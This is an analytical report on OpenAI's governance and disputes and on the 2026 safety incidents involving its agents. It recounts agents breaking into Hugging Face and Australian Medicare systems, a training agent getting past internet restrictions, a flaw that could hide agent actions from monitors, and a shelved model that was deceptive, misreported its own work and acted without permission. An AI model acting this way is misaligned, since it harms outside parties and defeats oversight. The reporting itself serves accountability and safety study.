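Delaware gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors who did not sit on the corporation's board. OpenAI already had one, Zico Kolter, and on 9 September 2026 it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as the second, about six weeks before the deadline. The Report Card called this the bare minimum because nine of the eleven directors still sat on both boards, including two finance executives who had joined in July.

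The appointment was a bigger concession than the number of seats suggests. Neither agreement required the second director to know about AI safety, but Not For Private Gain had asked for a new director with relevant expertise. OpenAI therefore gave the critics something the attorneys general had not demanded, though only after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, when it had an obvious reason to look more careful. The Report Card also claims that the agreement requires the Foundation to staff and fund its safety committee properly, but California's signed text contains no such requirement. This is a real gap, because part-time directors can hardly check the work of thousands of employees by themselves.

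The Charter also proved a weaker concession than it looked. A lawyer in Jennings's office had called it "one of the key concessions that we got", and Not For Private Gain hoped it would revive OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project. Six months later, OpenAI published new principles without that promise. California's agreement cites the Charter by web address without attaching a dated copy, and OpenAI does not have to notify Bonta before changing the Charter.

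The attorneys general continued to scrutinize OpenAI after the 2025 agreement. Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta opened a formal investigation and Jennings served a subpoena after the Hugging Face attack. On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the Foundation and the corporation, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The reported claims are public nuisance and unfair business practices, not breach of the 2025 agreement.

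Bonta's office said OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. According to the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the company responded to subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly, published an independent report and strengthened its safeguards, and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has. No court has tested the allegations. But if Bonta's account is right, the regular meetings he won in 2025 did not get him the information he wanted. He had more leverage when OpenAI was waiting for his decision on the restructuring than a year later.

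### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk tried to undo the restructuring in federal court. He accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of "stealing a charity", and also asked for $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-member jury in Oakland, California, unanimously found that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims.

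The statute of limitations gave Musk three years after a harm to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He filed in 2024. The cut-off dates for his three claims were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and the jury found that any harm to him occurred before those dates. Musk had argued that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. OpenAI answered that he should have known sooner, given his early role in the company.

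The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the verdict confirmed that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jury did not rule on Musk's motives. Musk correctly said that the court had not ruled on the merits. He also said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, but the court had not found that either.

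Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but there is no clear evidence that he has done so. Headlines that summer about an appeal there concerned a different case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

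## What insiders said and how critics were treated

Former OpenAI insiders have rarely testified under oath, though some did in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Most others have given their accounts in resignation posts, essays and interviews, where nobody could cross-examine them. Even so, insiders know things that system cards and contracts leave out, such as which warnings managers heard and what managers did about them. Many had criticized OpenAI from within and can also describe how it responded.

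### Who spoke and what they could see

| Speaker | When | Position | What they were placed to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Head of alignment, co-leader of the Superalignment team | His team's requests for resources and the answers it got |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April to August 2024 | Governance researcher from 2022 to 2024 | Staffing and publishing in his field, but not leaders' private discussions |
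| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | Senior adviser on readiness for AGI | Policy research and the company's control over it |
| Steven Adler | 2025 | Safety researcher; led product safety in 2021 | Product decisions until about late 2024 |
| Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley | Trial, 2026 | Directors until November 2023 | What Altman told the board |
| David Robinson | October 2026 | Led the writing of safety reports | Testing and disclosure for 12 model launches |

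Leike, one of OpenAI's most senior safety researchers, explained his resignation in a series of posts on 17 May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). He also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time before reaching a breaking point. Later reports about his team's computing power support the part of his complaint that is easiest to check. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, which gave him an interest in OpenAI's reputation, but his former colleagues told reporters the same thing.

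Ilya Sutskever, who had led the team with him, announced his own departure the same week and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". Praise from staff who left in this period is hard to interpret because OpenAI's exit agreements forbade them to disparage the company.

Leike and Sutskever were part of a larger group of people who left OpenAI. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures of people known for their concerns about AI safety, including two whom OpenAI had dismissed. One of the eight, Kokotajlo, said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly "around the time of AGI". In August he told Goldman (2024), for *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety were left. At an assumed normal turnover of 20% a year, a group of 30 would lose about four people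 in eight months, compared with about 14 by his count. OpenAI did not publish its own figure, but Goldman named eight people who had left after Leike and Sutskever.

Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up", but he could not speak for all of them. John Schulman, a co-founder who left for Anthropic that August, wrote that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. Kokotajlo himself said that some remaining researchers had moved to other teams, where they could do similar work.

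He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about AGI's risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. Brundage left two months later and gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons, which lends this complaint some support. Brundage was otherwise much gentler. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other laboratory was ready for AGI, and he did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find that controversial.

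How much these departures matter depends partly on how close one thinks AGI is. Kokotajlo believed that OpenAI was "fairly close" to it and unprepared. Goldman cited prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who considered the danger overhyped. If they are right, OpenAI may have lost little when these people left. But even someone who agrees with them can accept Kokotajlo's evidence that the company was paying less attention to one group of critics.

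Adler described one case in an October 2025 essay for The New York Times, also published by DT Next as *Moral hazard*. He wrote that in 2021 his team discovered that a prominent customer's role-playing game was using OpenAI's models to produce sexual stories, some involving children. According to one analysis, more than 30% of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd". After months of debate, OpenAI banned all erotic uses of its models. This is one of the few detailed accounts of OpenAI's safety staff changing a commercial decision in the company's early years of selling products, although it comes from someone who took part.

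In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults because it had "mitigated" the mental health problems connected with ChatGPT. Adler objected that Altman had offered little evidence. OpenAI published figures that month on signs of psychosis and suicidal thinking among users, but no earlier figures to show whether these had become less common. Adler no longer had inside information about these decisions. His best-supported criticism was of the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI admitted it had not tested for sycophancy. He estimated that such a test needed less than $10 of computing power. Even so, he wrote that he believed OpenAI wanted its products to be safe.

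The 2026 trial revealed less about safety than its publicity suggested. Judge Gonzalez Rogers made clear early on that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Toner and McCauley, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, testified that there had been concerns about his truthfulness. They had reason to defend their vote, but Transformer cited reports that Sutskever had compiled 20 examples of Altman misleading OpenAI's executives. An investigation had concluded by March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information, according to The Washington Post. This evidence is about whether the board could rely on what Altman told it, which matters for safety because a board can't easily act on a safety complaint without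 reliable information.

### David Robinson's resignation

Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. On 3 October 2026, shortly after resigning, he published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and does not take the care he thinks necessary, according to passages quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

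Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, arguing that strengthening safeguards only after problems appear makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as models become more capable. He thought AI companies should work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. He also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

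In a statement that Mint quoted, OpenAI replied that it was not letting its models get ahead of its ability to control and protect them, and that it slowed down when necessary by stopping training or withholding a model. This is compatible with much of what Robinson wrote, because a company can stop after an accident and still run its experiments in a way that makes the next one likely. The attack on Hugging Face and later incidents confirm that failures were happening, but whether they were a necessary part of learning or the result of carelessness is a matter of judgement.

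Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his alone, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. The firm may help explain the attention he got, but it has no bearing on whether he was right. He had been more hopeful a month earlier. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* quotes a post in which he said things at OpenAI "are indeed changing significantly by the day", although he did not know whether they were changing fast enough. So he saw the company react to the summer's incidents before he decided its reaction was inadequate.

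### People who leave and people who stay

Contented employees seldom resign and publish their reasons, so the public hears disproportionately from unhappy ones. A list of departures can also suggest more concern about safety than there was. Of the ten other senior people Mint listed as leaving in 2026, seven had worked in areas such as sales, marketing, science or robotics, and only three in safety, ethics or the study of AI's future.

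Employees who stay are also a biased sample. In November 2023, 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. The letter is strong evidence that most employees wanted to keep working for him, but many were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that his dismissal had put in doubt. Leike, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner, who later complained about safety, apparently did not sign, so they were already in a minority before they left.

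Employees who criticize the company and remain there are especially useful witnesses. In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government to slow AI development to a safer pace. The number comes from *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who supported the petition. It shows that employees who weren't leaving were worried too, though the petition was about the whole industry and not about how OpenAI treats complaints.

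### Helen Toner's paper

Altman's best-known dispute with an individual critic was with Toner, a member of OpenAI's board. *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper on costly signals that she co-wrote, contrasted Anthropic's delay of Claude with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which it said had encouraged other companies to cut corners. The New York Times reported the following month that Altman had complained to Toner about the paper. In an email to colleagues, he wrote that he had reprimanded her and that criticism from a director carried a lot of weight. He considered the paper dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic work.

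Altman reasonably pointed out that a regulator might quote a director's published criticism. A chief executive can also fairly ask directors to raise problems in private first. But the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission, which might sometimes require them to embarrass the business, and the board was supposed to supervise Altman.

More seriously, according to reports that Transformer cites, Altman then made one director falsely believe that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. If he did, he responded to Toner's criticism by trying to remove her. The email is good evidence that he objected to the paper, but the rest depends on the accounts of directors who had fallen out with him. Toner and McCauley left the board when Altman returned as chief executive that November.

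### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Both had worked on the Superalignment team, and Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted at the time that it was unclear what they were accused of leaking.

Aschenbrenner gave his account of his dismissal in an interview that Mowshowitz summarized in *OpenAI #8*. He said he had written a memo warning that spies, especially China's, might steal OpenAI's models and research secrets. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board, and OpenAI's human resources department gave him an official warning for doing so. Before dismissing him, OpenAI asked about his views on safety and his team's loyalty. The main official reason for the dismissal was that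 he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers six months earlier. But *OpenAI #8* also quotes him as saying OpenAI told him it was firing him, rather than giving him another warning, because of the security memo.

Mowshowitz had seen no denial when he wrote in June, but in July OpenAI told The New York Times that Aschenbrenner's concerns had not led to his departure, and that it had dealt with the security incident and informed the board before he joined. The newspaper confirmed that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023, which makes Aschenbrenner's worry about security more credible. But nobody has published a document about his dismissal. Both sides could be partly right, since he may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have punished less severely in someone who had not gone to the board.

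### Exit agreements

The exit agreements are the clearest case in which documents confirmed what insiders said. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and that people who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreements also forbade signers to mention the promise. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, and estimated that the equity he was giving up made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

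Altman responded on 18 May, the day after the report, and confirmed that OpenAI's exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said that he had not known about it, that the company had never used it, and that this was one of the few times he had been truly embarrassed while running OpenAI. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested equity. His signature doesn't prove that he was lying, since chief executives sign many papers they have not studied, but the documents show that the power was formally established and not just a threat by an overzealous manager.

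On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from their promise not to disparage the company unless the promise had been mutual. OpenAI took less than a week to do this, and it fully answered the central complaint. The concession was significant even though little money changed hands, because OpenAI gave up a threat that might have kept hundreds of people quiet. The episode is also evidence of how effective such threats can be. Before May 2024, the public could not know how many former employees had wanted to criticize OpenAI and decided they could not afford to.

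OpenAI had reasons besides safety to give way. Every employee with equity had a personal interest in the rule, including those with no complaint about safety, and recruiting would have been harder if people doubted that they really owned their shares.

In a June letter reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, current and former employees of OpenAI and other laboratories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to report concerns to directors, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against staff who go public when other methods fail. OpenAI agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). But the signatories wanted an alternative for people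 who did not trust the company to act on a hotline report.

### Subpoenas to nonprofits

OpenAI used its lawsuit with Musk to demand documents from groups that had criticized its restructuring. NBC News found that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits by October 2025, including The Midas Project and Nathan Calvin's group, Encode.

Calvin said a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home during dinner in August. OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then supporting SB 53, the state's AI safety bill. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project said OpenAI had asked him for a list of the journalists, congressional offices, former employees and others his group had talked to about the restructuring.

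Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had chosen to support Musk in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. That was a legitimate question, because Musk was a competitor and an opponent in the case, and a secret payment from him would have been relevant. Encode said it had no such funding. But OpenAI could have asked about money without asking for messages about a state bill that had little apparent connection to Musk's claims. Even an unreasonable subpoena can burden a small group of critics, because they have to pay a lawyer to respond whether or not a court would enforce it.

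Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected publicly. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his whole career by saying so. There is no public sign that OpenAI punished him. He was still at the company months later and had become its chief futurist by the time he left in 2026. His fear is still informative, because it shows that a senior employee whose job was devoted to OpenAI's mission thought mild criticism might end his career there.

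### The dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people from its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni had worked on the same investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

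All three researchers had spoken openly about their worries. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Balesni had posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

#### The leak investigation

Korbak and Balesni were trying to preserve people's ability to read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Researchers had used such text to find out what the agents that attacked Hugging Face were doing. Models with some new designs could reason for longer while writing down less of their thinking, which might make them more capable but harder to monitor.

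That summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni helped write a similar one at OpenAI. Balesni said he discussed it with a director and a senior executive, then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorized the two to speak. METR had also hired Greenblatt to help with the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's Slack and the messaging app Signal.

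On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. In September its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Security officers found that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt to disappear, according to the Wall Street Journal's account, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

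#### The two accounts

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR through channels that OpenAI had not approved | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety groups, which he took to mean that OpenAI suspected a leak | He had authorization, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
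| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI's research leaders said on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), they alleged "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. They said that OpenAI was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes, encouraged fierce internal debate about safety and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct with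 multiple violations. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. She said the company did not object to Wang's access to the executive's email in itself.

The researchers had published their own account the day before, in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They denied leaking to The Information and said they had no reason to, because the article had damaged their work on an agreement between companies. They also denied sharing confidential information or going beyond what their jobs required. They said they had heard a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board, but that nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them. They told the Journal they had never received a written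 explanation of what they had mishandled.

The fired safety researchers think the real reason for their dismissal was their safety work. Korbak suspects it was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor models, and Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a letter, they warned that conduct that was normal a month earlier could now apparently get people fired, and that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to outside evaluators, keep its models monitorable and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

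OpenAI has not disclosed which rules each researcher broke, what information they mishandled, who received it or what the further breach of trust was. The Information's source is still unknown. Investigators reportedly named Greenblatt to Balesni as the suspected leaker, but Greenblatt denies giving the publication confidential information.

#### What the evidence supports on each side

Several facts favour the researchers. OpenAI removed three prominent internal critics at once, soon after an embarrassing investigation that two of them had taken part in, and gave them no written reasons. What it told Wang also seems inconsistent with its later statement that her access was not the problem, unless OpenAI objected to how she used that access. Aschenbrenner's case had already involved an alleged leak to outside researchers and a critic who had gone to the board.

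Some evidence also supports OpenAI's account. The company knew about the three researchers' views and still trusted them with some of its most sensitive work. Hundreds of employees signed the pacing petition, and there are no reports that OpenAI dismissed anyone for signing. Its secrets about model design are valuable, and Anthropic also tells its staff not to share such designs with METR. No one disputes that Korbak used Signal to communicate with Greenblatt. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice, which is true in much of Silicon Valley, but they also destroy records that could clear someone of leaking. Privacy and employment law may give OpenAI good reasons to say little.

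The public evidence does not establish why OpenAI dismissed them. It better supports the claim that the dismissals would discourage others, because that effect does not depend on the motive. An employee who hears that colleagues lost their jobs over contacts with outsiders, but not what they did wrong, has good reason to avoid such contacts. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, and those colleagues have not spoken publicly. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's current staff had not commented on the case, which may reflect fear or respect for confidentiality.

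OpenAI said within days that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. The three researchers had asked for open contact with outside safety groups, but the programme for outside assessors that OpenAI announced in November limited which staff could talk to the assessors.

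## Decisions that cost OpenAI time or money

In the same months as the dismissals, OpenAI twice paused training of its strongest models, withheld a model it had planned to release and delayed selling shares to the public. Safety critics had long wanted steps like these. A simple decline in sensitivity doesn't explain these decisions well, because OpenAI made them when its revenue and its need for investors were greater than ever.

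All of them followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face.

| Decision | Date | What it covered | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training pause | Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Hold on the largest planned run | Announced 18 August | One reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
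| Restricted release of GPT-6 Astra | From 3 September | Stronger cybersecurity abilities, for vetted users only | Vetting still in place in November |
| No share offering in 2026 | 12 September | The listing for which OpenAI had filed draft papers | Until 2027 at the earliest |
| Second training pause | From 20 September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | 28 September | A planned public release | Permanent for that version |

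### The training pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped all jobs in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided job by job what could resume. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), many jobs involving Astra were still waiting for better-protected systems in mid-August, and OpenAI was moving its safety research to those systems first. OpenAI later said in its *Path to Astra* announcement that it had restarted its largest run on 28 August.

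The second pause began after an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent at least 20 questions to an outside chatbot, including one about the capital of France. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand (The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*). OpenAI abandoned that model's training. It resumed work on its other top models on 1 October, without live internet access, but seems not to have announced this for three weeks, until 23 October, the date given in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

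OpenAI has not said how much either pause cost. In August it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026), which summarizes an interview with TIME, reports that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, or about $137 million a day. The table shows what the pauses would have cost if various assumed shares of that computing power had stood idle.

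| Share idle | August, 14 days | September, 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $96 million | $75 million |
| 20% | $384 million | $301 million |
| 100% | $1.9 billion | $1.5 billion |

At 20%, the two pauses together would have cost about $685 million, roughly 6% of OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter. The figure may be lower, because OpenAI could use the chips for other work. OpenAI also used a vast amount of computing power to have its own agents attack the training systems, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Closer monitoring was a continuing expense, which OpenAI said it would not pass directly to customers (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*).

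Lost time probably mattered more to OpenAI than idle chips. Anthropic had already overtaken it in annualized revenue, with more than $65 billion against roughly $40 billion, and Altman admitted to TIME that OpenAI's research had fallen behind where the company wanted it to be.

#### Why OpenAI paused

The incidents best explain the timing, since each pause followed an escape. OpenAI also began the first pause partly in anticipation of its own rule for models at the Critical threshold, which it suspected Astra might reach. Altman preferred a broader explanation, telling Axios in early September that people should not read everything into one incident and that the reason for caution was how fast the models were improving (Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*).

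Fear of liability alone might well have led OpenAI to the same decisions, including the pause. By late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and another break-in during training would have added to that list while state officials were investigating.

Pressure from rivals explains little about the August pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic then maintained its own guardrails prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might require a pause. OpenAI therefore had no similar pledge to match. By the second pause, Altman had publicly agreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the industry should slow down, so continuing to train after another escape eight days later would have been embarrassing.

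Public criticism may have had some effect on how OpenAI resumed. In September, an OpenAI security engineer who posts anonymously wrote that nearly every one of his posts drew five to ten comments telling the company to disconnect its models from the internet. He thought this showed how little the public understood about training, in which thousands of researchers build and alter environments that depend on many outside resources. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, which recounts his comments, Steven Adler also argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, "in Iowa" or elsewhere, and questioned whether the added safety was worth the burden for one company acting alone.

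A month later, OpenAI did much of what the commenters had asked, and it now trains its strongest models on stored copies of web pages and simulated sites. By then, its own test agents had found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected the training systems to the outside world, which was reason enough to make the change. Anthropic had also begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its decision. There is no sign that the commenters persuaded anyone, though they turned out to be right about the remedy.

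### Astra and its shelved successor

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 27 days after deciding that the model might have Critical cybersecurity abilities. The day before the release, Altman told Axios that he expected progress on alignment and safety to set the company's pace from then on. OpenAI had not published an earlier release date, so nobody outside the company can tell how long safety work delayed the model, if it did.

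OpenAI's restriction on its strongest cyber abilities is easier to observe. Through a programme called Daybreak, it offers them only to defenders and researchers it has vetted. This presumably cost it some sales, but vetted access can also be lucrative. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) notes that OpenAI vets the users of its life-science model, GPT-6 Rosalind, and charges three times as much for it as for the previous one. The framework required safeguards for Astra in any case, so the restriction shows that OpenAI kept an inconvenient promise, but not that critics had any influence.

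OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that safety concerns could stop a product. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dropped the release because of problems its researchers had raised during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model was not among those it had paused a week earlier.

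In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, despite its testers' doubts, and afterwards promised to let bad behaviour block a launch. Its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the best public evidence that it kept that promise, but it is not a very demanding test. The promise was about models that users like, and Altman said on CNBC that Astra would not have been good for users and that withholding it was part of the normal course of business. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it "peculiar that we even debate this", because nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*).

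The decision also cost OpenAI less than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers had only just received an upgrade. OpenAI hopes to train further models from the same base model, which would preserve part of its investment. Within days it also released GPT-6.1 Sol, another model in the series. Sol may have passed the tests that the withheld model failed, but its release means that OpenAI held back one model without slowing its releases in general. Mowshowitz had just suggested that Anthropic reciprocate OpenAI's caution by holding back its own strongest models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released another Astra or Sol upgrade, which it did almost at once.

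Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, publicized a motion on the day the news broke for an emergency order to stop the development of ChatGPT until outsiders had approved its safeguards. The motion came too late to explain OpenAI's decision, which rested on tests the company had already run. Liability is a more plausible motive, because the internal results would have been very damaging in court if GPT-6.1 Astra had harmed someone. Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative called the decision "great news" but wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend only on the company's voluntary process.

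### The postponed share offering

Altman told Fortune on 12 September that, given everything happening with safety, this was "an ill-advised moment to go public". Other evidence suggests safety was not the original reason for waiting. The New York Times had reported in June, before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI will not go public this year* (2026). The offering might have valued the company at $1 trillion. One consideration at the time was the listing of Musk's SpaceX, whose shares rose and then fell sharply, and markets had been unstable since (Exame's *Altman diz que IPO da OpenAI em 2026 seria "imprudente"* (2026)).

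OpenAI had apparently not settled whether to file for an IPO in 2026, since Engadget's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't file for IPO this year* (2026) mentions a different report that it would file as soon as September. The summer's incidents may therefore have led OpenAI to wait. But there were commercial as well as safety reasons to wait, because investors would pay less for a company whose agents had recently attacked other firms and whose legal exposure was still unclear.

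The cost of the delay depends on how easily OpenAI could raise money elsewhere. Selling 5% of the company in a listing at a $1 trillion valuation would have raised $50 billion, enough to cover more than four quarters of losses at the latest rate. But OpenAI continued to raise money privately, and if the November press reports are right, investors valued it at $1.25 trillion, more than the valuation mentioned for the listing. Waiting may therefore have cost OpenAI nothing, so the postponement is weak evidence that it would give up money in response to safety criticism.

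Staying private could still help safety, though only until the shares go on sale. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI must be able to make decisions that are not obviously in the interest of its business and shareholders, and a listed company would find that harder.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI was slower to tell outsiders what its models had done to them. During training and testing, its models gained unintended access to Australian government websites. One was a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this breach in August and reported it to Australia on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. It released Astra in between. According to the Russian site The Geek, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized and admitted that the company had not responded properly.

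OpenAI may have needed time to confirm what had happened. But issuing a warning is far less expensive than halting a training run, and Australia could not check its own systems for damage until it knew about the incident. Although this is only one case, it suggests that the company found engineering delays easier to accept than embarrassment.

Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

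In November OpenAI described a policy that partly addresses slow disclosure. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if staff disagree, the internal Safety Advisory Group decides. OpenAI promises to disclose failures when possible and appropriate, but it still judges when disclosure meets those conditions.

### Safety cases

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to operate. Suppose a developer claims a model cannot reach the internet during training. Its safety case would describe the barriers, the results of tests in which strong models tried to get through them, what those tests might have missed, and who would stop the run if a barrier failed. A reviewer can then challenge each step. The escape on 20 September would have refuted both the claim about barriers and the claim that someone would promptly stop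 the run.

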